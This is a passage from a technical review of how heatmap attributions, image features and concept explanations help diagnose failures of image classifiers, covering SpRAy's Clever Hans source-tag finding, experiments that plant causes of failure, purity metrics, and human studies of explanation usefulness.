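| Head pose, detailed simulator | 14.8% | 50.8% | 33.4% and 66.0% |
| Face landmarks | 56.8% | 74.0% | 60.8% and 98.0% |

In 25 of the 26 clusters, the error rate was significantly higher than for random images. The expressions clearly describe parts of the input space where errors are more likely, but most are far from a complete account of the failure. On average, the head-pose networks still got about half the matching images right. The test also doesn't measure how many of the original photographs fit the expression for their cluster.

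It isn't clear how much of this success is due to the heatmap clusters. SEDE searches for images the network gets wrong, so it might find expressions with high error rates even if it started from arbitrary groups of photographs. Running it on shuffled clusters would show whether the grouping matters, but the evaluation doesn't include this control.

The retraining results are more encouraging. Fahmy and colleagues retrained the networks on simulated images that matched SEDE's expressions and measured their accuracy on real photographs. With the detailed simulator, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 69.7%, compared with 60.7% for images selected by HUDD and 55.6% for random ones. With the simple simulator, it rose from 51.7% to 56.2%, while both alternatives lowered it. The landmark network improved from 80.1% to 86.1%.

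These gains suggest that the expressions capture something that matters in real images. However, the researchers measured the improvement on the same photographs whose errors had guided the search, and the head-pose photographs all show one person. The improvement could be smaller for drivers who are not in the photographs.

### Source tags in horse photographs

Researchers have also found causes they could name in heatmap clusters without a simulator. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. SpRAy clusters the heatmaps of a whole set of images, not just the misclassified ones. They were looking for models that give the right answer for the wrong reason, like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

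SpRAy computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class and shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and shape. It then treats each heatmap as a point in a network of neighbours. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the strength of the link between heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ as

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

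with links only between near neighbours. If the network of heatmaps falls into four separate parts, a matrix built from these links has four eigenvalues equal to zero. In practice the parts are rarely completely separate, so SpRAy looks for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates distinct clusters. A person then inspects them.

The best-known result concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a source tag in or near the bottom left corner, which is a line of text naming where the picture came from. SpRAy revealed four strategies that a classifier used to recognise horses. One relied on the horse and its rider, one on hurdles and other features of riding events, and two on the source tag. This classifier was an older type called a Fisher vector model, not a deep neural network.

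Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the cause by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the model no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a deep network they examined for comparison. The two models had almost the same average precision on horses, 80.5% and 81.6%, so their test scores did not reveal the difference. The edits are stronger evidence than a match between a cluster and a simulator setting, because changing the supposed cause changed the output.

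SpRAy split the pictures with the tag into two clusters, one portrait and one landscape, even though the tag should be easy for heatmaps to find because it is small and appears in nearly the same place in every picture. The split probably occurred because resizing the heatmaps moves and stretches the tag differently in the two formats. A feature that recorded whether a picture has a tag would have identified the same cause but put all these pictures in one group.

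The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps before clustering them, but SpRAy revealed that the deep network had learned to use plain blue strips at the borders of pictures as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needs square pictures, so the software filled the empty borders by repeating the pixels at the edge, which usually produced these strips in pictures of aeroplanes. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

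Later researchers have adapted SpRAy. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scales it up and plots the heatmaps as points on a plane so people can look for clusters by eye. It also calls the number of clusters a critical decision. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) clusters both brain scans and their heatmaps, which makes it possible to check whether a group reflects what the classifier uses or only how the scans look. The 2026 reproducibility study tests SpRAy on MNIST zeros, with half of them coloured red and all other digits left white. It notes that Lapuschkin and colleagues gave no explicit reason for preferring spectral clustering to other techniques.

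## Experiments in which the cause of failure was planted

Simulator settings describe an image, but they don't identify which property made the network fail. Researchers can get closer to the cause by planting it. They add a defect, such as blur or a face mask, to a set of images and collect the ones that the network then gets wrong. They can then group the failing images by defect, which gives groups that anyone can understand. Comparing a method's clusters with these groups is like comparing them with a feature map whose only axis is the planted cause. In the largest experiment of this kind, general image features did better than heatmaps, although the choice of defects probably favoured the general features.

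The design assumes that the planted defect caused the failure, which is doubtful if the network often fails without it. The head-pose network in the HUDD study misclassified more than half of its test images without any added defect, so when it misclassifies a blurred image, the cause may be the angle of the head. Experimenters can reduce this problem by adding defects only to images the network had classified correctly. Even then, the defect may be only part of the cause, for instance if blur causes errors only when the face is turned away.

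### Purity and coverage

The purity of a cluster is the largest share of its images that have the same planted cause. If $n_c$ images in cluster $C$ have cause $c$, then

$$\text{purity}(C) = \max_c \frac{n_c}{|C|}$$

Coverage is the share of planted causes that an engineer could find. A cause is covered if at least one cluster consists mostly of images with that cause. The next table shows, with an invented set of 100 failing images, why both measures are necessary.

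| Cluster | Blurred | Dark | Noisy | Masked | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 95% |
| 2 | 2 | 28 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 6 | 71% |

The average purity is 85%, but no cluster would lead an engineer to the masks, so coverage is three out of four. Coverage also depends on how pure a cluster must be to count. If the threshold were 90%, only blur would be covered.

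Purity resembles the Gini score from the digit comparison, but purity is the largest share in a cluster, while the Gini score is the sum of all the squared shares. If 80% of a cluster's images share a cause, its Gini score is between 0.64 and 0.68, depending on how the remaining images are divided. Zohdinasab and colleagues described average Gini scores of about 0.65 as relatively low, so the same degree of mixing can seem like fairly good agreement when reported as purity and poor agreement when reported as a Gini score.

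Purity has a chance level too. With four equally common causes, random clusters of five images have an average purity of about 50%, while random clusters of 100 have about 30%. If one cause accounts for most of the failures, even large random clusters will have high purity. Like Gini similarity, both measures give a perfect score to a method that puts each image in its own cluster.

The result also depends on how the experimenter defines the causes. A method might separate faces whose left eye is hidden from faces whose right eye is hidden, or it might group them together. Both groupings are pure if the experimenter counts a hidden eye as one cause, but the combined cluster is only about 50% pure if the left and right eyes count as separate causes, although an engineer might find it just as useful.

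### Grouping failures without examining the network

The main alternative to heatmaps in these experiments is general image features from a network that someone else trained for another purpose. In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) used such features in SAFE, a method they designed to replace HUDD. HUDD needs access to the inner layers of the failing network, and companies that buy their networks from suppliers often lack that access.

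SAFE passes each failing image through VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. It keeps 512 numbers from one of the last layers, not the predicted class. It then compresses these to 256 with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most.

The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, groups images that lie in dense regions. An image is a core point if some minimum number of images lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Core points within $\varepsilon$ of each other belong to the same cluster, so a cluster can be long or curved. An image that isn't a core point joins a cluster if it is within $\varepsilon$ of one of the cluster's core points. DBSCAN leaves out the remaining images as noise. For the head-pose network, SAFE set $\varepsilon$ to 0.9 and the minimum to 9, and found 20 clusters among 1,580 errors.

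Leaving out noise can make the clusters purer, because it removes the most ambiguous images, but it can also hide a rare cause of failure. Attaoui and colleagues show a cluster of ten images in which the eye is in an unusual position, and note that DBSCAN would have discarded all ten if the minimum number of points had been above 10.

General image features describe the whole image, as stroke thickness does, but they are not interpretable, because nobody can say what the 300th number, for example, measures. They are not attributions either, because, like the digit features, they contain no information about the failing network.

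Attaoui and colleagues first tested SAFE on failures with no planted cause, using the same simulator settings and unsafe values as the HUDD study. The table gives the share of clusters in which the variance of at least one setting fell by 90% or more, and the share of listed unsafe values that at least one cluster matched. The SAFE figures are medians over ten trained versions of each network, except the landmark network, which had only one.

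| Network | Clusters, HUDD | Clusters, SAFE | Variance down 90%, HUDD | Variance down 90%, SAFE | Unsafe values found, HUDD | Unsafe values found, SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 16 | 25 | 93% | 100% | 71% | 92% |
| Drowsiness | 14 | 26 | 29% | 100% | 50% | 64% |
| Head pose | 17 | 24 | 82% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Face landmarks | 71 | 64 | 85% | 90% | not tested | not tested |

SAFE did better than HUDD in every comparison in the table, but not at every threshold. When the variance had to fall by only 80% for a cluster to pass, all of HUDD's head-pose clusters passed, compared with 92% of SAFE's.

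A method that never examines the failing network matched the simulator settings at least as well as the network's own heatmaps did. HUDD's earlier match with those settings is therefore good evidence that the images in a cluster look alike, but weak evidence that the heatmaps captured the network's reasons for failing.

The comparison doesn't show why SAFE did better. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that its features capture shapes, edges and corners that heatmaps miss, and that DBSCAN can find clusters of any shape. But SAFE differs from HUDD in its features, compression step and clustering algorithm, so any of these could be responsible. SAFE also produced more clusters for the three networks with listed unsafe values, which gave it more chances to match them. The number of clusters can't be the whole explanation, though, because SAFE did slightly better on face landmarks despite producing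 fewer clusters.

SAFE's groups can also be too coarse. One of the networks decides whether a person in a real photograph is wearing eyeglasses. HUDD divided this network's errors into 14 clusters, but SAFE found only two in each of the ten runs, with a median of 822 errors per run. The two clusters may be people with glasses and people without, a division an engineer could have made from the labels.

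### Naming what a cluster has in common

Because SAFE's features have no names, a person has to work out what the images in each cluster have in common. Attaoui and colleagues tested this step with 19 doctoral students. Each student saw random samples of 5, 10 and 15 images from three clusters and chose descriptions from a list, such as "The eyes are abnormally open". They could also answer that none fitted.

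Of the 19 students, 17 (89%) identified the correct property with 5 images, 16 (84%) with 10 and 14 (74%) with 15. The differences are not statistically significant. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that larger samples are more tiring to examine and more likely to include an image that doesn't fit the pattern. They conclude that five images per cluster are enough.

The students had an easier task than an engineer would, because they chose from a list that contained the right answer, which an engineer would have to think of. The test also didn't include random groups of images. If students often chose a description for these too, the high scores would be weaker evidence about the clusters.

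### Ninety-nine ways to form the groups

To separate the effects of features and clustering algorithms, researchers have to vary one at a time. *DNN Explanation for Safety Analysis* (2023) does this with 99 pipelines, each combining a way of describing images, an optional compression step and a clustering algorithm. Attaoui and colleagues published the study in a peer-reviewed journal in 2024 under a new title.

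Some pipelines use general image features, either as they are or after fine-tuning (further training) the network that produces them on images from the task. Others use heatmaps of the failing network. A third group uses autoencoders, networks trained to compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the image from that list. The list serves as a description of the image. Like general image features, its numbers have no ready-made meaning and don't depend on the failing network.

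The researchers planted nine causes of failure in images for six networks. Median purity was 80% for pipelines that used general image features without fine-tuning and 65% for those that used heatmaps or autoencoders. The best of the 99 pipelines reached 94.9%. It combined general image features with DBSCAN and UMAP, a projection method that, like t-SNE, is designed to keep similar images close together. The researchers report that it also formed distinct clusters for the different causes, even those that were rare among the failures.

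When Attaoui and colleagues designed SAFE, they found that UMAP and principal component analysis produced clusters of similar quality, and they chose principal component analysis because it was faster. They measured quality with the silhouette score, which Zohdinasab and colleagues also used to choose their t-SNE settings. UMAP's later success suggests that this score is a poor guide to whether clusters match the causes of failure.

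The 65% figure is a poor estimate of how well heatmaps work. It combines them with autoencoders, which the study puts in the same category but which otherwise have little in common with heatmaps. It also doesn't match the study's results for individual networks, which give a median of about 52% for these pipelines. Using the lower figure would widen the gap with general image features, but it still wouldn't show how much of the gap is due to heatmaps.

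The results for one heatmap pipeline, which combines HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN, are even harder to reconcile. When the researchers turned to failures that the networks had before any defect was planted, they listed the pipeline's purity on the planted failures as 99%, but the detailed results for the same three networks average about 66%. If 99% is right, heatmaps with a suitable clustering algorithm can recover planted causes about as well as any method in the study, but if 66% is right, this pipeline is worse than the typical one based on general image features.

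A median over pipelines also shows only how well a type of feature does with an average choice of compression and clustering, including combinations that nobody would use after seeing the results. An engineer who wants to know what heatmaps can do would learn more from comparing the best heatmap pipeline with the best pipeline of each other type, with each chosen using failures that don't count towards the final score.

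The same research group has since moved away from heatmaps. Attaoui and Pastore (2025) present ClusterXplain, a debugging tool with 36 pipelines, all based on general image features. They describe its accuracy at identifying failure scenarios as high, but the summary of the tool gives no figures.

### Causes that affect every pixel

The 99-pipeline study attributes the weaker results for heatmaps to causes that affect the whole image. A heatmap shows which regions or neurons mattered, and a defect that changes every pixel doesn't make any one region stand out. This agrees with the earlier prediction that heatmaps would group local defects well and do badly on blur and poor lighting.

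The way LRP works gives this explanation some support in the case of darkness. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input), halving an image's brightness halves every neuron's activation. LRP divides relevance according to each neuron's share of the total, and those shares stay the same, so the new heatmap is the old one at half strength. Clustering would therefore still tend to group the image with others that show a similar face or scene. The argument holds only approximately for real networks, because darkness could never cause an error in a classifier without biases, which would give the dark image the same label as the original.

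The choice of defects makes the explanation hard to test with the study's averages. Four of the six networks received only whole-image defects (noise, blur, scaling and darkness), so at least two-thirds of any average that weights the networks equally comes from conditions in which heatmaps should struggle. A study with mostly masks and other local defects might have produced a much smaller gap, or even reversed it.

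The head-pose and seat-occupancy networks are more informative because some of their planted causes were local. If the explanation is right, the gap between heatmaps and general image features should be smaller for these two networks than for the other four. Even a clear difference wouldn't confirm the explanation, since the networks also differ in task, training data and image type. A better experiment would plant a mask in some photographs and blur in others from the same set, then run both through the same network.

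Autoencoders offer another check because they describe the whole image. If they also did badly on blur and darkness, the way heatmaps show location couldn't be the only cause. This makes it important to report autoencoder and heatmap results separately.

Heatmaps may also score lower because purity measures how well a method recovers the names of the defects, which describe the images rather than what happens inside the network. Suppose blur and darkness both hide the edge of the eyelid, and a drowsiness detector fails in both cases because it can't find that edge. A heatmap that reflects the network accurately might look the same for both, so clustering would combine them and purity would fall to about 50%. General image features would probably separate them, because blurred and dark photographs look different. The image features would then score higher, even though the heatmaps would tell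 the engineer more about the network.

Purity measures how well a method's groups match the categories that people used to create the failures, so neither a high nor a low purity shows whether the method found the mechanism behind them. Repairing the network for one defect could test whether that defect shares a mechanism with another. For example, if retraining the network on blurred images also eliminated its errors on dark images, the two defects would have shared a mechanism, and a method that grouped them together would have been right.

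### Planted signals in the training data

Blurring a test image damages the input to a network that may otherwise work well. Researchers can also plant a cause of failure in the training data, so that the network learns to rely on something it should ignore. The source tags in the horse photographs had this effect, though nobody had planted them to test the network. In their 2022 paper *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and three co-authors used medical X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They could then confirm that the trained network relied on the planted signal.

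This study is especially relevant here because it tested attributions and a method based on human concepts on the same signals. To test for a concept, a user collects images that show it and images that don't, then finds the direction in one of the network's inner layers that best separates the two sets. The concept's score is the share of images for which a small step in that direction raises the output for the class. If moving towards "striped" raised the score for the class on 90 out of 100 images, the concept would score 0.9. (The study also tested a third type of explanation, which ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction.)

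Adebayo and his co-authors mainly studied what happens when the user doesn't know which signal to look for. They compared explanations from networks that relied on a planted signal with explanations from normal networks. The two sets of explanations should differ enough on ordinary images for a user to notice that something is wrong. When an image contains the signal, the normal network's explanation should not make it look as if that network relies on the signal too.

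None of the three types of explanation was effective when the signal was unknown, and blur was especially difficult. This supports the view that attributions have trouble with causes that don't appear as a distinct object. With concept scores, as with feature maps, a user can test for blur only after thinking of it and collecting blurred examples. When nobody suspects the real cause, attributions and concept scores may both miss it.

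The attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a network depended on a planted signal when it didn't. Clustering the heatmaps could therefore group all the images with a tag because the tag is visible, even if the network ignores it. Such a cluster would have perfect purity for "tag". A grouping experiment should therefore include a network that doesn't rely on the planted signal, much as the digit comparison needed an untrained copy of its network. The 2026 reproducibility study of SpRAy, which coloured half of the MNIST zeros red, could use a network trained on uncoloured digits as this control.

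*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, an earlier study by Adebayo and colleagues (2020), planted a wider range of faults. In one test, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing all the birds against one kind of background and all the dogs against another. The attributions showed that the network was using the background. This case favours heatmaps because the background occupies a definite region that a person can easily see isn't part of the animal.

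Attributions were less useful for other faults. They didn't reliably identify mislabelled training images. Some methods also produced nearly the same heatmap after the researchers replaced the weights in the network's upper layers, as Guided Backpropagation had done in the 2018 randomisation tests. Whether heatmaps can reveal a known defect thus depends on both the defect and the attribution method, so an average over many planted causes can be misleading.

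The 2020 study also tested whether people could use the attributions to identify networks with planted faults. Participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw images with a network's predicted labels and attributions, then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. They generally failed to identify the faulty networks from the attributions and relied mainly on whether the predicted labels looked right.

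## Which explanations people accept

In the second half of their 2023 comparison, Zohdinasab and colleagues asked people whether an explanation of a single error made sense. This is a simpler judgement than the one Adebayo and colleagues' testers had to make about a whole network. In more than a third of the answers about digits, people accepted no explanation. Zohdinasab and colleagues also concluded that heatmaps and feature maps are highly complementary, because people usually accepted one kind but not the other. The published counts are equally consistent with the possibility that accepting one kind was unrelated to accepting the other.

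### The 2023 questionnaires

The respondents were software engineering researchers. They filled in 29 questionnaires about digits and 19 about film reviews, each covering ten misclassified inputs. A person could fill in one questionnaire for each task, so the 48 questionnaires may come from fewer than 48 people.

Each item showed one input with three explanations. The feature map explanation showed the input's three feature values. The Integrated Gradients and LIME explanations were heatmaps over the image for digits, and bar charts of the words with the largest attributions, up to ten, for reviews. Respondents could select every explanation that made sense to them, or none.

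The digits were real handwritten images from MNIST, unlike most of those in the grouping experiment. They were presumably ten of the eleven 5s that the network misread in the test set.

| Explanation accepted | Digits (290 answers) | Reviews (190 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 71 (24%) | 74 (39%) |
| Integrated Gradients | 87 (30%) | 125 (66%) |
| LIME | 64 (22%) | 60 (32%) |
| None | 108 (37%) | 25 (13%) |

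(The paper gives LIME's share for reviews as 31%.)

For digits, no technique was clearly ahead. Integrated Gradients was the most popular explanation for four images, the feature map for another four and LIME for two. The most lopsided result was for the 5 with the closed upper loop, where 23 of the 29 respondents accepted the Integrated Gradients heatmap and five accepted the feature values. For another digit, 12 people accepted the feature values and two accepted Integrated Gradients. For a third, 17 people rejected every explanation.

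On nine of the ten reviews, more respondents accepted Integrated Gradients than any other explanation, but they often accepted the feature map as well. On one review, 14 of the 19 accepted Integrated Gradients and 11 accepted the feature map. The feature map showed more negative than positive words, and the Integrated Gradients heatmap gave weight to the word "stupid". Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that people found both convincing, which is plausible because the two explanations give compatible reasons for reading the review as hostile.

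The two tasks differ in ways that probably made the digits harder to explain. A positive review that the network gets wrong must have been labelled negative, so respondents knew which mistake they were explaining. In the digit question, as printed in the paper, they learned only that the computer took the 5 for "another digit". A high count of negative words is also an obvious reason for a negative label, whereas a count of light pixels doesn't obviously explain any label, especially to respondents who saw the values for one digit without the rest of the feature map.

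### How often people accepted two explanations together

For digits, Zohdinasab and colleagues report that respondents accepted only the feature map 36 times, only Integrated Gradients 58 times and only LIME 45 times. Respondents accepted the feature map together with Integrated Gradients 24 times, and together with LIME 14 times. The researchers base their claim that the explanations are complementary on these numbers, and they do not discuss the overlap between the two heatmap methods.

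That overlap follows from the other counts. The feature map's total of 71 must equal 36 + 24 + 14, minus the answers that accepted all three explanations, which the sum counts twice. There were therefore three such answers. The total for Integrated Gradients then gives

$$87 = 58 + 24 + x - 3,$$

so respondents accepted Integrated Gradients and LIME together $x = 8$ times. The LIME total provides a check, and it fits, since $45 + 14 + 8 - 3 = 64$. The counts add up to 179 answers that accepted something. With the 108 that accepted nothing, this makes 287, three short of 290, possibly because a few answers were blank.

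The next table compares these overlaps with those expected if the choices were unrelated. If people accept the feature map in 71 of 290 answers and Integrated Gradients in 87, and the two choices are unrelated, they should accept both in about $71 \times 87 / 290 \approx 21$ answers. The last column gives the total when the expected overlap is calculated separately for each digit, because some digits suited one technique much better than another. The expected values and the overlap of 8 are calculated from the paper's published counts; the paper does not report them.

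| Accepted together | Observed | Expected if unrelated | Expected, digit by digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map and Integrated Gradients | 24 | 21 | 19 |
| Feature map and LIME | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Integrated Gradients and LIME | 8 | 19 | 16 |

The overlaps between the two levels are close to what we would expect if the choices were unrelated. Respondents accepted at least one of the two heatmaps in 35 of the 71 answers where they accepted the feature map, and in 108 of the 219 where they didn't. Both shares are 49%, so knowing whether someone accepted the feature map doesn't help predict whether they accepted a heatmap.

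In most answers, people accepted just one kind of explanation, mainly because they accepted each of the three less than a third of the time. At those rates, they would seldom accept two together. If they had judged each explanation independently, we would expect them to accept exactly one in about 124 answers, compared with the 139 observed.

The two heatmap methods were the only pair that people clearly tended not to combine, although they are supposed to be the same kind of explanation. Perhaps respondents saw the heatmaps as two versions of one picture and selected the better one, but saw a set of numbers as a separate answer. The heatmaps may also have highlighted different parts of the digit. The questionnaires thus give some indirect evidence, which the grouping experiment did not, that the two heatmap methods differ from each other at least as much as heatmaps differ from features.

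Leaving out the 108 answers that accepted no explanation makes even unrelated choices look mutually exclusive, because anyone who remains and rejected both heatmaps must have accepted the feature map. Someone defending complementarity could still argue for leaving them out, on the grounds that an error nobody can explain is little evidence about which explanations go together. Among the remaining 179 answers, all three observed overlaps are lower than the 35, 25 and 31 that the same calculation predicts, but unrelated choices could also produce that shortfall.

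For reviews, people often accepted both levels of explanation. For one review, 11 of the 19 respondents accepted the feature map and 17 accepted Integrated Gradients, so at least nine accepted both. Summed over the ten reviews, these minimums show that at least 40 of the 74 answers that accepted the feature map also accepted Integrated Gradients. Zohdinasab and colleagues also report that people usually accepted the two levels together for reviews, though they still see the levels as substantially complementary in the remaining answers.

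These calculations treat the 290 answers as independent, but they came from 29 people who gave ten each. Lenient respondents might accept several explanations every time while strict ones accept none, which would raise all the overlaps and could hide a weak tendency to choose one level over the other. Analyzing the individual questionnaires could separate the two effects.

### Why acceptance is not evidence of faithfulness

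The questionnaires measure plausibility. Respondents saw an input and some proposed reasons for the error, but they could not test what the network would do if the input changed. Including fake explanations, such as a heatmap from an untrained network or the feature values of a different digit, would have shown how much of the acceptance depended on the network. People might well have accepted some of the fake heatmaps, since MNIST heatmaps can trace the digit even when the network has learned nothing useful.

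A rejected explanation isn't necessarily unfaithful either. The 37% of answers that accepted nothing could reflect poor explanations, or accurate explanations of strange behaviour.

### Guessing what the network will do

A harder test is to ask people to predict the network's output. If an explanation conveys how the network works, people who have seen it should predict better than people who haven't. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, used this test on errors. They told crowd workers that an image classifier had mislabelled a photograph, gave them the correct label, and asked them which of five other labels the classifier had chosen. The four labels it hadn't chosen were picked at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some workers also saw five heatmaps from three attribution methods.

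Heatmaps made people less accurate at this. In a first experiment with 200 photographs, half of them with heatmaps, workers picked the right option 73% of the time with heatmaps and 81% without. Most of these workers had taken part in both conditions, so Shen and Huang ran a stricter version in which separate groups saw the same 200 new photographs with or without heatmaps. Accuracy was 63% with heatmaps and 73% without. The two experiments involved 150 workers, and both differences were statistically significant.

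The damage depended on the type of error. Shen and Huang sorted the errors by apparent cause and found these accuracies in the second experiment.

| Apparent cause of the error | Photographs | With heatmaps | Without heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network looked at only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| Network chose another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| Two classes look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
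| Network relied on the background or scene | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| Correct label was itself doubtful | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Errors between similar-looking classes account for nearly all of the overall drop, because they are both common and badly affected. Heatmaps seemed to help slightly when the cause involved location, such as attention to the wrong object, but those differences were not significant. This roughly matches the argument that heatmaps show where a network detected something but not what it detected. Errors due to backgrounds fit less well, since a heatmap can highlight a background.

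The task may also have made heatmaps look worse than they are. With four random labels as alternatives, the network's wrong label is often the only option that resembles the photograph, so workers could do well by ignoring the network and comparing the options with the photograph. Five extra images would then mainly distract them. Harder alternatives, such as other labels that the network scored highly, would require workers to know more about the network.

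Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, removed a different shortcut by showing people explanations only during training. Participants studied five images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for seven new images without explanations, and repeated this twice. The study measured a method's usefulness as these participants' accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations. A score of 1.2 would mean that explanations raised accuracy by a fifth.

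The study had 1,150 online participants across three tasks. In one, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In another, it sorted leaves into two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart. In the third, which concerned failures, a standard ImageNet classifier had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes and was wrong on half of the images participants saw.

Colin and colleagues tested six heatmap methods but no concept-based ones. Fel, Picard and colleagues used the same three tasks in *CRAFT* (2022) to test explanations based on concepts. Concepts are patterns that recur in a network's inner layers. CRAFT finds them automatically and illustrates each with a set of image crops and a heatmap of where the pattern occurs. The researchers also tested an older concept method, ACE, and a version of CRAFT without the heatmaps. The table gives the usefulness scores.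 Grad-CAM is a method that makes coarse heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
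| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Heatmap made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

CRAFT did best on the first two tasks, although its lead on the leaves was tiny. On the foxes, no method of either kind helped participants predict the network. The three concept methods scored between 0.78 and 0.88 there, about as well as tossing a coin. Participants without explanations were right about 60% of the time, so a coin toss would score about 0.83. Each condition in the heatmap study had only about 30 participants per task, so small differences between methods mean little.

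These results are hard to reconcile with Colin and colleagues' explanation for the failure of heatmaps. They found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, so they proposed that people also need to know what the network detected in those regions, such as the shape of a fox's ear. CRAFT was designed to supply this information, but it didn't help with the foxes. Its concepts may have been too coarse to separate two kinds of fox, or the network's mistakes may follow no rule that people can learn from 15 examples.

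CRAFT's concepts also differ from the interpretable features in a feature map because the network determines them, and they have no names until a person looks at the crops and names them. Fel and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a classifier labelled "shovel". They interpret the two most influential concepts as dirt and ski pants, which people often wear while shovelling snow. This explanation is more satisfying than a highlighted leg, but the fox results are a reason to be careful with satisfying explanations of errors.

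The last row of the table is a control of the type that the 2023 questionnaires lacked. Its heatmaps highlight whatever stands out in the picture, without using the network. Participants who saw them did slightly worse than people with no explanation on two of the three tasks, so the gains from real heatmaps on the husky task can't be due merely to having something extra to look at. Colin and colleagues also compared usefulness with a standard measure of faithfulness, similar to the occlusion test. The more faithful methods were not more useful and may have been slightly less so.

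### Practitioners looking for bugs

Engineers need to find out what is wrong with a network but seldom need to predict its next output. They can use several kinds of explanation together to find faults. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 machine learning practitioners do this in one-hour sessions. The researchers had planted faults in the training data of the network, which identifies ten species of bird. For example, a cactus appeared in every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker and in no others, so the network learned to recognise the cactus.

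The practitioners could look at SmoothGrad heatmaps of individual images and at text that named features such as "cactus" or "red crown". For each feature, the tool also showed how often the network used it and how often it led to a correct prediction. This is close to a comparison of low-level and high-level explanations, except that the named features came from crowd workers' descriptions of the highlighted regions of the heatmaps. The text therefore couldn't contradict the heatmaps as an independently computed feature could.

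All but one of the practitioners preferred heatmaps to text because, they said, they could scan several images quickly. But most of them knew little about birds and couldn't always tell what a highlighted patch represented, so they also read the text to find out which part of the bird it was. Lists of features helped them spot frequent problems, such as the network's use of water to identify a duck, but they understood rare errors better from individual images. In one case, the network mistook an American goldfinch for a pine grosbeak, a red bird, because the brightness of the photograph made the goldfinch look reddish. The list of features had no entry for brightness, so no one could have found this cause from it.

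Two-thirds of the practitioners identified bugs successfully. The average score was 3.5, with one point for a bug with a suitable correction and half a point for a bug alone. It excludes three experienced participants who found fewer than two bugs and whose way of working didn't suit the tool. It also counts bugs that the researchers brought up after a period of free exploration. No group worked without explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed.

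The researchers knew which faults had been planted, so they could tell when practitioners were mistaken. One practitioner decided from a few images that the network relied too heavily on colour for most species, then looked only for images that confirmed this. Others assumed that whatever the heatmap highlighted in a correctly classified image must be a legitimate feature. Until the researchers prompted them, they often overlooked faults that produced correct labels for the wrong reason. In each case, people accepted an account of the network that seemed reasonable, even though they had two kinds of explanation available.

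### Preferences in later studies

Later studies have compared heatmaps with concepts named from the start, which are closer to the features in a feature map. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, had 24 trained annotators rate explanations from 20 methods on 1,000 images. Some methods produced heatmaps, while others used concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict a list of named concepts, such as wing colour, and then predict the class from that list.

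The annotators rated heatmaps better on five of the six questions, including whether the explanation was easy to understand and whether they could trust it. The exception was how much an explanation changed when the researchers strongly altered an image and the network got it wrong. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may simply take less effort to read. The practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study gave the same reason.

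One question asked annotators whether the explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class. This makes sense for correct predictions, but for errors it can lower the score of a faithful explanation. If a network labels a dog as a cat, a faithful explanation may highlight the dog, which few people would give as a reason to say "cat". The comparison also involves different networks, because a concept bottleneck model explains only itself, while most heatmap methods can explain an ordinary classifier.

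*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of whether named concepts help people make decisions. In one, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a concept bottleneck model that classified 70% of those images correctly. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from an accurate or an inaccurate model. Some participants in each study also saw heatmaps. Concept explanations led people to agree with the model more often but didn't significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions. Furby and colleagues note that people's trust in the model was sometimes misplaced.

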